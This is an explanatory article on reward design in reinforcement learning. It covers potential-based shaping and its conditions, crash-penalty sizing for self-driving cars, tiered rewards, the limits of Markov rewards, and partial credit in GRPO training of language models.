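| Square 2 to square 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Square 3 to the charger | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 2 |
| Square 2 back to square 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |
| Square 3 back to square 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 8 = −4.4 | −4.4 |

With the bonuses, going straight to the charger returns 3.6 + 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × 2 = 8.1, the same as the 0.81 × 10 it returns without them. The robot gets most of its reward earlier, but the negative bonus on the last step offsets the previous ones. Moving from the start to square 2 and back returns 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by repeating it.

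### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_N. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The robot receives γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and pays back the same amount when it leaves. The same happens with every state in between, and only the two ends of the sum remain:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

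If the last state has a potential of zero, the first term disappears. It also shrinks to zero if the task goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The sum is the same along every path the robot might take from there, so chance doesn't affect it.

The bonuses therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount. From square 3, the robot can enter the charger for a return of 2, or first step back and forth for a return of −4.4 + 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.1. The detour lowers the return by 1.9, just as it does without bonuses, when the two choices return 10 and 8.1. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which matters in practice because programs often don't find the best policy.

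### Why no other bonus is always safe

Suppose a robot can get from A to B in two moves, either through a garden or through a garage. If the bonuses come from a potential function Φ, their discounted sum is γ²Φ(B) − Φ(A) on either route, so they don't affect which one is better. If the designer instead gives a bonus of 1 for entering the garden and nothing for any other move, the robot will take the garden route even when the garage route is worth 0.5 more without the bonus.

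The same bonus would do no harm if the garden route were better anyway. A plain bonus of 1 for each forward step was also safe in the corridor when the reward for reaching the charger was 10. If that reward were 3, the robot would do better to pace, for a return of about 4.7 instead of 4. Any bonus that isn't a difference of potentials changes the best policy in some environment, and a designer who doesn't yet know the best policy may not notice.

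Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this half of the theorem requires a useful bonus to come from a potential function only if the bonus must be safe without any assumptions about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the original result on when potentials are the only option. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to rewards that preserve the best policies in a given task.

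### Conditions that designers miss

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the starting state has a potential of 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the shaped reward is 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 for reaching the first state and 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 for reaching the second. The robot therefore chooses the first state, although its original reward is 0.

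Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the final move. He now points out that this fails, because the states just before the end could have the same misleading potentials.

An episode that stops at a time limit also has a final state. If the robot in the corridor has only two moves, it can reach square 3 and keep bonuses worth 3.6 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 6.48 without reaching the charger. To prevent this, the designer has to treat the potential of square 3 as zero whenever the time limit ends the episode there. If the episode continues, square 3 can keep its potential of 8.

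This condition also explains why adding 3 to every reward made pacing the best policy in an earlier corridor, where each ordinary move earned a reward of −1. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward amounts to giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1), which is −30 here. This leaves the best policy unchanged in a task that never ends, but this task ends at the charger, so the charger's potential should have been 0 and the reward for the last move should have risen by 30 instead of 3. Going straight would then return 36.2 and pacing 20, the same difference of 16.2 as before the change.

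In games with several players, a potential at the end can change which strategies the players settle on. Grześ uses a game in which the first player chooses between a safe option, which pays 9, and a risky one. After the risky choice, both players pick a or b, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Suppose the designer gives the mismatched ending a potential of 30 and there is no discounting. A mismatch is then worth 20, so if the players were matching, each now has a reason to switch. Correct final potentials prevent this. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved that potential-based bonuses preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, even if each player has a different potential function. They also proved that, as in the single-player case, no other bonuses do so in general.

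Tasks that never end need potentials with an upper and a lower limit. Suppose a robot can collect worthless coins forever, and its potential doubles with each coin. Discounting reduces each new bonus by a tenth, but the doubling outweighs the reduction, so the robot's return from collecting coins grows without limit.

The discount factor in the bonus must also match the one the robot uses. Parr (2024) remarks in the lecture slides *Shaping* that people sometimes leave it out. Suppose the designer of the corridor omits it and also doubles the potentials to 0, 8 and 16. Each forward step between squares then earns a bonus of 8, and each backward step brings a penalty of 8. Because the robot discounts later rewards, the bonus for a forward step slightly outweighs the penalty for stepping back afterwards. The robot can get 11.8 by pacing between squares 2 and 3 forever, but only 10.3 by entering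 the charger.

Finally, an agent may earn a positive reward for single steps within a loop, as Bahrpeyma points out, although people sometimes describe the theorem as if loops earned nothing. Even the total for a loop can be positive. Suppose the potentials in the corridor are −10, −6 and −2, with 0 at the charger. The agent then earns 1.9 by stepping from the start and back, and 10 by repeating this forever. But it earns 18.1 by going to the charger, which is 8.1 more. A designer who finds a loop with a positive total therefore has to compare it with the alternatives before concluding that the bonuses are at fault.

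### Potentials as a first guess

Many programs learn by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each move, the program compares this estimate with the reward it got plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. It then moves the estimate a fraction of the way toward that sum.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such programs. One receives potential-based bonuses. The other receives none, but its estimates for each state start higher by that state's potential. After a move with reward r, the first program finds a difference of

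r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

and the second finds

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

where Q stands for the first program's estimates in both lines. The two expressions are equal, so both programs make the same corrections as long as they have the same experiences.

In the corridor, the program with bonuses starts with every estimate at 0. When it steps from square 1 to square 2, it receives 3.6, which is 3.6 more than its estimate for square 1. The program without bonuses receives nothing for this step, but its estimate for square 2 starts at 4. After discounting, that is also 3.6 more than its estimate for square 1.

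Within each state, the second program's estimates differ from the first's by the same amount for every action. The two programs therefore choose actions the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between estimates. This is true of nearly all the usual methods, including choosing the action with the highest estimate and occasionally trying another at random.

The result makes the theorem less surprising, because a potential function acts as an initial estimate of how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. A wrong estimate can waste a great deal of the program's time, but it doesn't change the true values the program is learning. Wiewiora warns that when a program must find a goal, estimates that start too low may make the time it needs to reach the goal even once grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

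For programs that store their estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises writing the potentials into the table at the start instead of using bonuses. A neural network has no such table, so the bonuses can still be useful there. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence between bonuses and starting estimates carries over to networks.

### Choosing a potential that helps

The most informative potential for a state is the best return the program can get from there. In the corridor these values are 8.1, 9 and 10. With these potentials, every correct step gives a reward of 0, while stepping back gives −1.71 from square 2 and −1.9 from square 3. The robot then has to look only one move ahead, but a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task.

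Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. In one of their tests, which Klassen describes, a robot crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each move. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In another test, the robot had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. If the direct journey takes about 20 moves, their formula gives a potential of −18 before the first flag, and each flag raises it by 4.

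Potentials can fail to help even when they equal the true values. Müller and Kudenko tested such potentials on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with a reward only at the goal. When the program's estimates started at 0, it learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. With estimates starting at 1, even the correct moves turn out worse than estimated, so the program keeps trying alternatives. With estimates starting at −1, wrong moves also turn out better than estimated, so the program tends to repeat whichever move it tried first.

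A designer can compensate by adding the same constant to the potentials of all states except the final ones. In the corridor, subtracting 10 from the three potentials raises the reward for each ordinary move by 1, but for the last move by 10. In a task with several possible endings, a program may then hurry towards whichever ending it finds first.

Discounting can also give the bonus the wrong sign when the potential changes only slightly. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a robot moves from a state with a potential of 8 to a slightly better one with 8.5. Its bonus is 0.9 × 8.5 − 8 = −0.35, a penalty for real progress. When potentials are negative, a robot that slips from −8 to −8.5 gets a bonus of 0.35. These errors cancel over a whole episode, but they can mislead a program that has just started learning.

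### Changing potentials and advice about actions

A designer may want to improve the potentials during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the amount added when the robot enters a state equals the amount subtracted when it leaves. Suppose the robot enters square 2 while the square's potential is 4, and the designer raises the potential to 6 before the robot moves on. Subtracting 6 when the robot leaves would penalise it merely because of the timing. The designer should subtract 4 this time and 6 on later visits.

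This is harder to get right when programs store old moves and learn from them repeatedly, as many do. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored bonuses. If the program recalculates only the potential on arrival, the bonuses no longer cancel. Recalculating both potentials with the latest function restores the cancellation, but each update then slightly changes the learning problem, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the program will learn well.

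Wiewiora and two colleagues extended potentials to actions, so that a designer can mark turning right in a certain state as promising. The learned estimate for each action is then too low by that action's potential. If turning right has a potential of 3 and turning left has 0, the estimate for turning right is 3 too low and the estimate for turning left is correct. The program has to add the potentials back before comparing actions.

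People usually find it easier to give direct advice, such as a point for each step to the right, than to invent a potential function. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a program that learns a potential function from arbitrary advice while learning the task. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as the learned potentials started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues showed that this claim was wrong in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

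The method adjusts the potentials until the difference between one and the next equals the advice. The bonuses are then the same as the advice, so they can reward loops as any other bonus can. With 3 points for each step to the right, the robot in the corridor would pace again. The original proof was wrong because it corrected for the potentials at the start of training, which were zero, instead of the current ones.

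Behboudian and colleagues derived the missing correction, but found that good advice then no longer sped up learning, because adding the current potentials back removes the advice from the program's choices. Their alternative keeps the advice separate from the task and lets it influence the program's choices fully at first, then reduces that influence to zero. In their experiments, this method learned faster with good advice and still reached the best policy with misleading advice, because the advice ends before the training does.

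### Bonuses for exploring

Programs in environments with very sparse rewards often receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses depend on everything the program has seen so far, and they can distract it from the task. One solution is to give the bonuses during an episode and cancel them with a penalty at the end. Because of discounting, the penalty for each bonus must grow with the time since the program received it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 1,000 moves before the end requires a penalty of about 23,000.

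Deductions of this size may be one reason the method does badly in long games. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are very rare. They also tested a version that makes a deduction for each bonus after a delay, and the fading advice of Behboudian and colleagues. None of the three did better than a program that kept its exploration bonuses.

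Forbes and colleagues propose changing a bonus only when it would alter the ranking of actions. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8, and bonuses add 1 to the first and 5 to the second. The second would then look better, at 13 against 11, so the method cuts its bonus to just under 3. It would have left a second bonus of 2 unchanged. They report that this method did better on *Montezuma's Revenge* than the program with unaltered bonuses.

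The method doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues, because it uses information about the particular task to decide which bonuses are safe. In practice, that information is the program's own estimates of how much each action is worth. The guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on stable policies, so it offers little protection while the estimates are still poor.

### Potentials from pictures

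In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) get their potentials from a vision-language model, a program that can answer questions about images. They give it pairs of pictures from a simulated robot's attempts and a short description of the goal, and ask which picture is closer to that goal. A second model learns from these answers to score each picture, and they use the score as the potential.

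An earlier method used such scores as the reward itself, so mistakes by the vision-language model could change the robot's goal. When the scores are used as potentials, the same mistakes should only slow learning. Müller and Kudenko could therefore use small, cheap models that make more mistakes, and they report faster learning on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Meta-World and Franka Kitchen. They also found that the accuracy of the answers was related to how much they sped up learning.

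The design follows the conditions closely. Final states have a potential of zero and all other potentials lie between 0 and 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the step that reaches it always earns at least 0.1 in total. If square 3 in the corridor had a potential of 12, the robot would lose 2 by stepping into the charger. That would still be its best move, because it would lose more by stepping back, but a program early in training could easily learn to avoid the charger.

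Müller and Kudenko recalculate both parts of every stored bonus whenever the potentials change. This is the safer of the two methods, but it doesn't settle how well the program learns from a reward that keeps changing. Their experiments are better evidence on that question than the theorem.

### Points for people

Designers of apps and courses face a similar problem when they reward people with points and badges for intermediate steps, usually without a rule for how many to give. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, Lieder and Griffiths used the theorem to set the points.

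In the experiment, 250 people recruited online played a game in which they flew an aeroplane between six cities, gaining or losing points on every flight. After each flight, the game had a one in six chance of ending, which corresponds to a discount factor of 5/6. The only profitable plan was a circuit of four cities whose flights were worth 140, −30, −70 and −30 points. To follow it, players had to take the flight that lost 70 points, although another flight from the same city lost only 30.

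One group saw the true points. Two groups saw points that included potential-based bonuses. For one of these groups, the bonuses were calculated from each city's true value, and for the other, from a rough estimate based on the city's distance to Smithsville, where the flight worth 140 left from. A fourth group saw points that included a plain bonus of 50 for every flight that brought them closer to Smithsville. Lieder and Griffiths also subtracted the average bonus from every flight. This didn't change which flights were best, because nothing the players did affected how long a game lasted.

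| Bonus included in the points | Median true score per game | Median time per choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18.75 | 1.72 seconds |
| Potential from true values | +5.00 | 1.14 seconds |
| Potential from distance | −5.00 | 1.65 seconds |
| 50 for each flight closer | −21.25 | 1.12 seconds |

Both kinds of potential-based bonus improved scores significantly, and the exact one worked better. The plain bonus made people faster but did not improve their performance. It led them into a circuit of three cities whose flights paid −70, −70 and 140, for a net of zero. Players earned two bonuses in every three flights on that circuit, but only two in every four on the profitable one. With practice, players in this group became less likely to choose correctly in Jonesville, where the two circuits diverge.

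Players in this game who receive bonuses based on the true values hardly need to plan, because they only have to pick the larger number. That group's good result therefore mainly shows that people follow a clear signal. The group with the distance-based potential is a better test of what a designer could achieve in practice, because its bonuses came from a rough guess and players still had to plan two or three flights ahead.

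The first experiment changed the points that determined players' pay. A second experiment recruited 400 people and gave some groups their bonuses as stars. These had no monetary value but earned the player's character promotions from trainee to senior captain. The median player lost 0.73 in-game dollars per game without bonuses and gained 0.42 when the bonuses were part of the dollar amounts.

The stars worked about as well when each flight's stars already combined its bonus with its dollar value, with a median gain of 0.17. When the stars showed only the bonus, players had to add stars and dollars themselves, as the instructions told them to. The median was then a loss of 0.50, not significantly better than with no bonus. Evidently, a correct bonus can fail because people don't do the simple addition it requires.

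The instructions also explained that the stars were there to help pilots make better decisions. Players may therefore have treated them as advice, much as people who train a virtual dog seem to use praise as a message. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the players' wish to be promoted.

Lieder and Griffiths later applied the method to procrastination. *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of experiments. In one of them, according to Scientific American, 120 people received a list of writing assignments, and 85 percent of those who used the tool finished everything, compared with 56 percent of those who didn't. Because the comparison group had no tool, this experiment, unlike the flight game, can't show whether points set by the theorem work better than points set by guesswork.

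A project at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems used "optimal brain points" to encourage people to learn a skill that was difficult at first but more efficient in the end. People who received the points kept trying after failures and mastered the skill.

Outside a game, somebody has to estimate how much each task on a person's list is worth and how much that person cares about later rewards. If those estimates are wrong, the points may still satisfy the theorem, but they will guide the person towards the designer's goals instead of their own. ELLIS's *Computing Optimal Incentive Structures*, a project page for this research, describes work on a to-do list app and on inferring people's preferences from their behaviour to set personal incentives.

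## How large should rewards and penalties be relative to one another?

Potential-based bonuses do not change which behaviour is best. That depends on the ordinary rewards, whose sizes the designer still has to choose. Suppose a self-driving car gets 1 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash. If the chance of a crash is q, driving earns (1 − q) − 10q on average. The car drives whenever q is below 1 in 11, because this average is then more than 0.

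If arriving, staying parked and crashing are worth A, S and C, the car drives when

q < (A − S) / (A − C).

The highest crash risk the car should accept depends only on how far the value of a crash falls below that of staying parked, relative to how far the value of arriving rises above it. Multiplying all three values by ten therefore doesn't change this limit. If the car should refuse any trip with more than a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and arriving is worth 1 more than staying parked, a crash must be worth 999,999 less than staying parked.

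### Testing published rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this test to published research. They reviewed 19 papers and pieced together the full details of ten, largely by writing to the researchers. They could apply the test to nine of these. For each, they estimated the return from three drives: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. They then calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, and converted it into kilometres per crash.

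Seven of the nine reward functions failed before that last step, because a drive that ended in a crash earned more than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by the standards of real roads. The table shows two of the failures and the two that passed.

| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
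| City driving, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The 2017 reward gives a point for every metre of progress and subtracts about 2 for a crash. A car that is halfway through a one-kilometre trip and reaches a dangerous junction can stop and keep its 500 points, or go on and try for another 500. Going on has the higher expected score even if the car is 99 percent likely to crash at once. In the 2020 case, the car loses points every second it is below its target speed, so even crashing scores better than staying parked.

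The junction reward looks much like the example of 1, 0 and −10, but the car also loses 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Waiting for the 20-second time limit therefore costs 1, and the car accepts a 16.5 percent chance of a crash instead of 9 percent. Since the crossing is only about 20 metres long, that comes to one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The crowd-driving reward, which has a much larger penalty that rises with speed, allows one crash every 1.02 kilometres. (The crash return that Knox and colleagues print for it, −515.71, leaves out the speed, but their final figure includes it.)

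They estimate from police reports that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than even the stricter of these two rewards would allow. To meet that standard at the junction, a designer could accept only one crash in about 100,000 crossings. Each crossing is worth 1.8 more than waiting, so the penalty for a crash would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to guess some speeds and trip lengths, and police reports miss many small bumps that a simulator counts as collisions. A 2,000-fold gap should remain after correcting for these errors. The test also compares the rewards for driving and not driving, which doesn't show how the trained cars drove. In all nine cases, arriving earned more than crashing, so a car that could avoid a crash and still arrive would earn more by doing so.

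### Why designers keep penalties small

A heavy penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. Suppose a completed trip earns 1 and a beginner crashes on half its trips. With a crash penalty of 10, it averages −4.5 per trip, so it learns to stay parked. With a penalty of 0.5, it averages 0.25 and keeps practising. Knox and colleagues respond to this objection that it concerns how the car learns, not what it should aim for. A designer can start from a policy that drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

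Training software can undo a carefully chosen penalty by clipping rewards to a fixed range, which many programs do to keep learning stable. Knox warns about this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, using the example of a car that receives 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the software clips these values to between −1 and 1, the car will accept any collision risk below 50 percent.

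Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the true value of every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation put the value of preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $10 and a crash would kill one person, the car should drive only when the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 1.16 million. Other outcomes are harder to price. For example, a reward for the share of the route completed gives the same average to a taxi that always stops halfway as to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

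Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, two of which are the comparison of crashing with staying parked and the risk calculation. Another is whether the reward measures results or gives hints about how to drive. Thirteen of the 19 papers used rewards that gave hints, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers closely, and none kept the hints separate from the true reward. A designer should also look for loopholes in what the program has learned, outcomes that the reward leaves out (such as a passenger's comfort), and outcomes that it counts twice, as when it penalizes a car for both a collision and the repairs.

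The last two checks concern how designers describe and choose their rewards. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discounting, time steps and stopping rules. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward, and all eight had adjusted it until the program drove acceptably. Knox reports in his slides that 92 percent of the 24 experts in a later survey had done the same in their latest project. He also reports that a reward tuned this way for one learning set-up can be a poor choice for another.

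Crash penalties were still largely arbitrary three years later. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes designers who set them by hand or scale them by damage or impact speed, and criticises the lack of any reward for driving safely relative to the risk. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds a graded penalty for risk itself, based on positions and movements of nearby vehicles and obstacles. A car can then learn from near misses, which are far more common than crashes, but the designer still has to decide how much risk a given amount of progress is worth.

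The ratio between two penalties matters as well. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only the collision penalties counted, a car forced to choose would take a 60 percent chance of hitting a cyclist over the certainty of hitting a vehicle, because the expected penalty would be 9 instead of 10. The car also earns rewards for speed and progress, so these numbers alone don't determine what it would do.

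### Ranking states in tiers

A designer who can't assign an exact value to every outcome may still be able to rank them. In *Tiered Reward* (2024), Zhou, Raman and colleagues work out how far apart the rewards for ranked states need to be. In the simplest version, every state is an obstacle, a goal or background, and the task ends at an obstacle or a goal. One policy *dominates* another if, by every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it.

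Putting the rewards in the right order doesn't guarantee such a policy. Suppose a robot loses 1 per move, gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 5 for entering lava, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A robot beside the lava and 20 moves from the goal would get about −8.7 by walking to the goal, so it would get a higher return by jumping into the lava. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid, all ranking lava below background and background below the goal. For 90.5 percent of them, the policy with the highest return was dominated.

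Their remedy is the condition

r(obstacle) < r / (1 − γ) < r(goal).

The middle term is the return from wandering through the background forever, which is −10 here, so the lava must be worth less than −10 and the goal more. With lava at −20, falling in at once returns −20 and falling in one move later returns −1 − 18 = −19, so postponing the fall always raises the return. Reaching the goal at once returns 1 and reaching it one move later returns −0.1, so arriving later always lowers the return. No policy can therefore dominate the best one, because it would have a higher return than the best one.

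The condition allows very different levels of risk. With a background reward of 0 and a reward of 1 for arriving, the reward for a crash can be −10 or −1,000,000. A car with the smaller penalty accepts a crash risk of up to 1 in 11, while a car with the larger one accepts up to about 1 in a million. The first car arrives more often and the second crashes less, so neither policy dominates the other. Zhou and colleagues deliberately treat such policies as equally acceptable.

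For k tiers, from worst to best, the condition becomes

r₁ < r₂ / (1 − γ) < r₃ / (1 − γ)² < … < r_k / (1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty per step in each tier must be more than ten times the penalty in the tier above it, for example 0, −0.1, −1.1, −11.1 and −111.1. A single step in one tier then brings a larger penalty than staying forever in the tier above, so the robot moves to a higher tier when it can and avoids dropping to a lower one.

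This spacing can make a robot too cautious. Suppose it stands in the −1.1 tier and the only way to the goal leads through one state in the −11.1 tier. Counting from the next move, the return is −11 for staying put and −11.1 for going through, so the robot never reaches the goal. Zhou and colleagues state a general guarantee, measured by first visits, that no other policy can match the highest-return policy at avoiding the worst tier and reaching each of the others while beating it on at least one of these. This robot is a counterexample, because the route it rejects reaches the goal without entering the worst tier. Their proof does work for time spent in each tier, where it shows that any policy that spends less time in the worst tier also spends less time, at some stage, in one of the others. That guarantee is much weaker, so a designer should check that the intended route never requires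 moving to a lower tier.

Tiered rewards sped up learning in experiments. One test used the grid in which a robot collects four flags on the way to a goal, with a tier for each number of flags. The program learned faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty of 1 per move, or with that penalty plus potential-based bonuses that used the tier values as potentials. The bonuses initially did far worse than the penalty alone, because with negative potentials the robot earns a bonus for staying in the same tier. Starting the program with very high estimates reduced that problem, but the tiered reward still led to faster learning.

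It also learned fastest in three small worlds presented as images, though results varied widely between runs in the one with four connected rooms. The comparison with the plain penalty is somewhat unfair, since the tiers give the program extra information about which states are close to the goal.

More tiers usually helped further, until the numbers became too extreme. With five tiers and a discount factor of 0.99, one set of rewards starts at 0 and −5 and falls to −5,050,505. Rescaling these rewards to between −1 and 0 puts the second-best tier at about −0.000001, which a neural network can hardly distinguish from the best tier's 0. Zhou and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.5 to narrow the gaps, but in the four rooms more than five tiers still slowed learning.

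### What no single reward can express

Some aims can't be expressed by any choice of reward values. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards that depend only on the current state and action, as most do in reinforcement learning. In one simple example with two states and two actions, no such reward can express the aim that the agent choose each action in exactly one state.

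Suppose a robot goes back and forth between doors A and B and either locks or unlocks each one. Its owner wants exactly one door locked and doesn't mind which. The robot's return is the sum of its discounted rewards at the two doors. Its total discounted reward at A is a₁ if it always locks that door and a₂ if it always unlocks it, and the corresponding totals at B are b₁ and b₂. The two acceptable policies return a₁ + b₂ and a₂ + b₁. The two unacceptable ones, with both doors locked or both unlocked, return a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies return more than both unacceptable ones.

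The owner could still reward locking A and unlocking B, which would produce one of the acceptable results, but could not use rewards to express that the other result is just as good. The owner could do so if the robot could see whether the other door is locked, because the reward could then depend on that.

Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it chooses. The state would have to include the robot's last move. Tasks that depend on more of the past quickly require an unmanageable number of states.

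They also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action. It then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share of sets with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

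Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first, because programs often fail to find the best one. They prove that a single reward can combine several aims only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't, for instance, put safety strictly first and use speed to break ties.

They also show that a reward can't generally make an agent averse to risk in the economist's sense. Suppose the agent's satisfaction is the square root of its total earnings, and it can have 5 for certain or an even chance of 11 or nothing. With no earnings so far, it prefers the certain 5, which gives 2.24, to the gamble, which averages 1.66. With 100 already earned, it prefers the gamble, which averages 10.27, to the certain 5, which gives 10.25. A reward that depends only on the current state and action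 can't produce both choices unless the state includes past earnings. A large crash penalty makes a car avoid crashes, but the car still ranks gambles by their average reward.

### A penalty or a limit?

A designer may also want to set a limit, such as driving as fast as possible while causing no more than 2 crashes per 1,000 trips. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function ranks policies as such a limit does, unless the limit makes no real difference or the two aims (here, speed and safety) coincide. A penalty for crashes can still lead to the same best policy as the limit.

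| Speed | Value per trip | Crashes per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 1 |
| Fast | 11 | 10 |

Medium is the best single speed within the limit, and any penalty between about 333 and 4,000 per crash makes the car choose it. If an urgent order raises the value of a fast trip to 60 and the penalty is 1,000, driving fast earns 60 − 10 = 50 and driving at medium speed earns 7, so the car drives fast. It accepts the expected penalty in exchange for the faster trip, as the Haifa parents may have treated the fine as a price for being late. The limit would keep the car at medium speed, which may well be the worse result if the car is an ambulance.

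The designer doesn't have to guess the penalty that enforces a limit. A common method adjusts it during training, with

new penalty = old penalty + step size × (crash rate − limit),

and never lets it fall below zero. Skalse and Abate cite a 2019 algorithm by Tessler and colleagues as one that solves problems with such limits.

With a penalty of 0 at the start and a step size of 10,000, the car first drives fast. Its crash rate is 0.008 above the limit, so the penalty rises by 80 per round. After five rounds it reaches 400 and the car switches to medium speed. The crash rate is now 0.001 below the limit, so the penalty falls by 10 per round until it drops below 333, and the car drives fast again for one round. From then on, one fast round follows every eight at medium speed, which gives an average of exactly 2 crashes per 1,000 trips, the limit. But a designer who stopped training after a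 fast round would have a car that crashes at five times that rate.

Very low limits are harder to enforce this way, because the program has to measure the crash rate. Suppose the limit is one crash per million trips, the true rate is 50 times that, and the program checks 1,000 trips per round. In about 95 percent of rounds, it sees no crash and lowers the penalty slightly. After a round with one crash, it raises the penalty by 999 times as much. The penalty rises on average, as it should, but it falls for long stretches between crashes.

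## Should a language model in training get partial credit?

After learning from text, language models usually go through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each answer typically gets a single reward, such as 1 if a maths solution ends in the right result or code passes all its tests, and 0 if not. But code may pass seven tests out of ten, and a letter may have the right length and tone but lack a date. The designer has to decide whether to give such answers partial credit.

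### When every answer fails

A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares answers to the same question with each other. It samples a group of them and gives each one an *advantage*,

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. As Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues point out in *F-GRPO* (2026), the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. If rewards are pass-or-fail, the model succeeds with probability μ and the group has N answers, the chance of learning something is

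1 − μᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

The chance that a model's eight answers to a question include both right and wrong ones is 99 percent if it gets the question right half the time, but less than 8 percent if it succeeds once in a hundred tries and less than 1 percent if it succeeds once in a thousand.

Partial credit can fill this gap. Suppose a prompt has three requirements, and the model meets each one 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only 0.8 percent of its answers meet all three, so under pass-or-fail grading, the rewards in a group of eight answers differ about 6 percent of the time. If each requirement earns a third of the reward, they differ more than 99 percent of the time.

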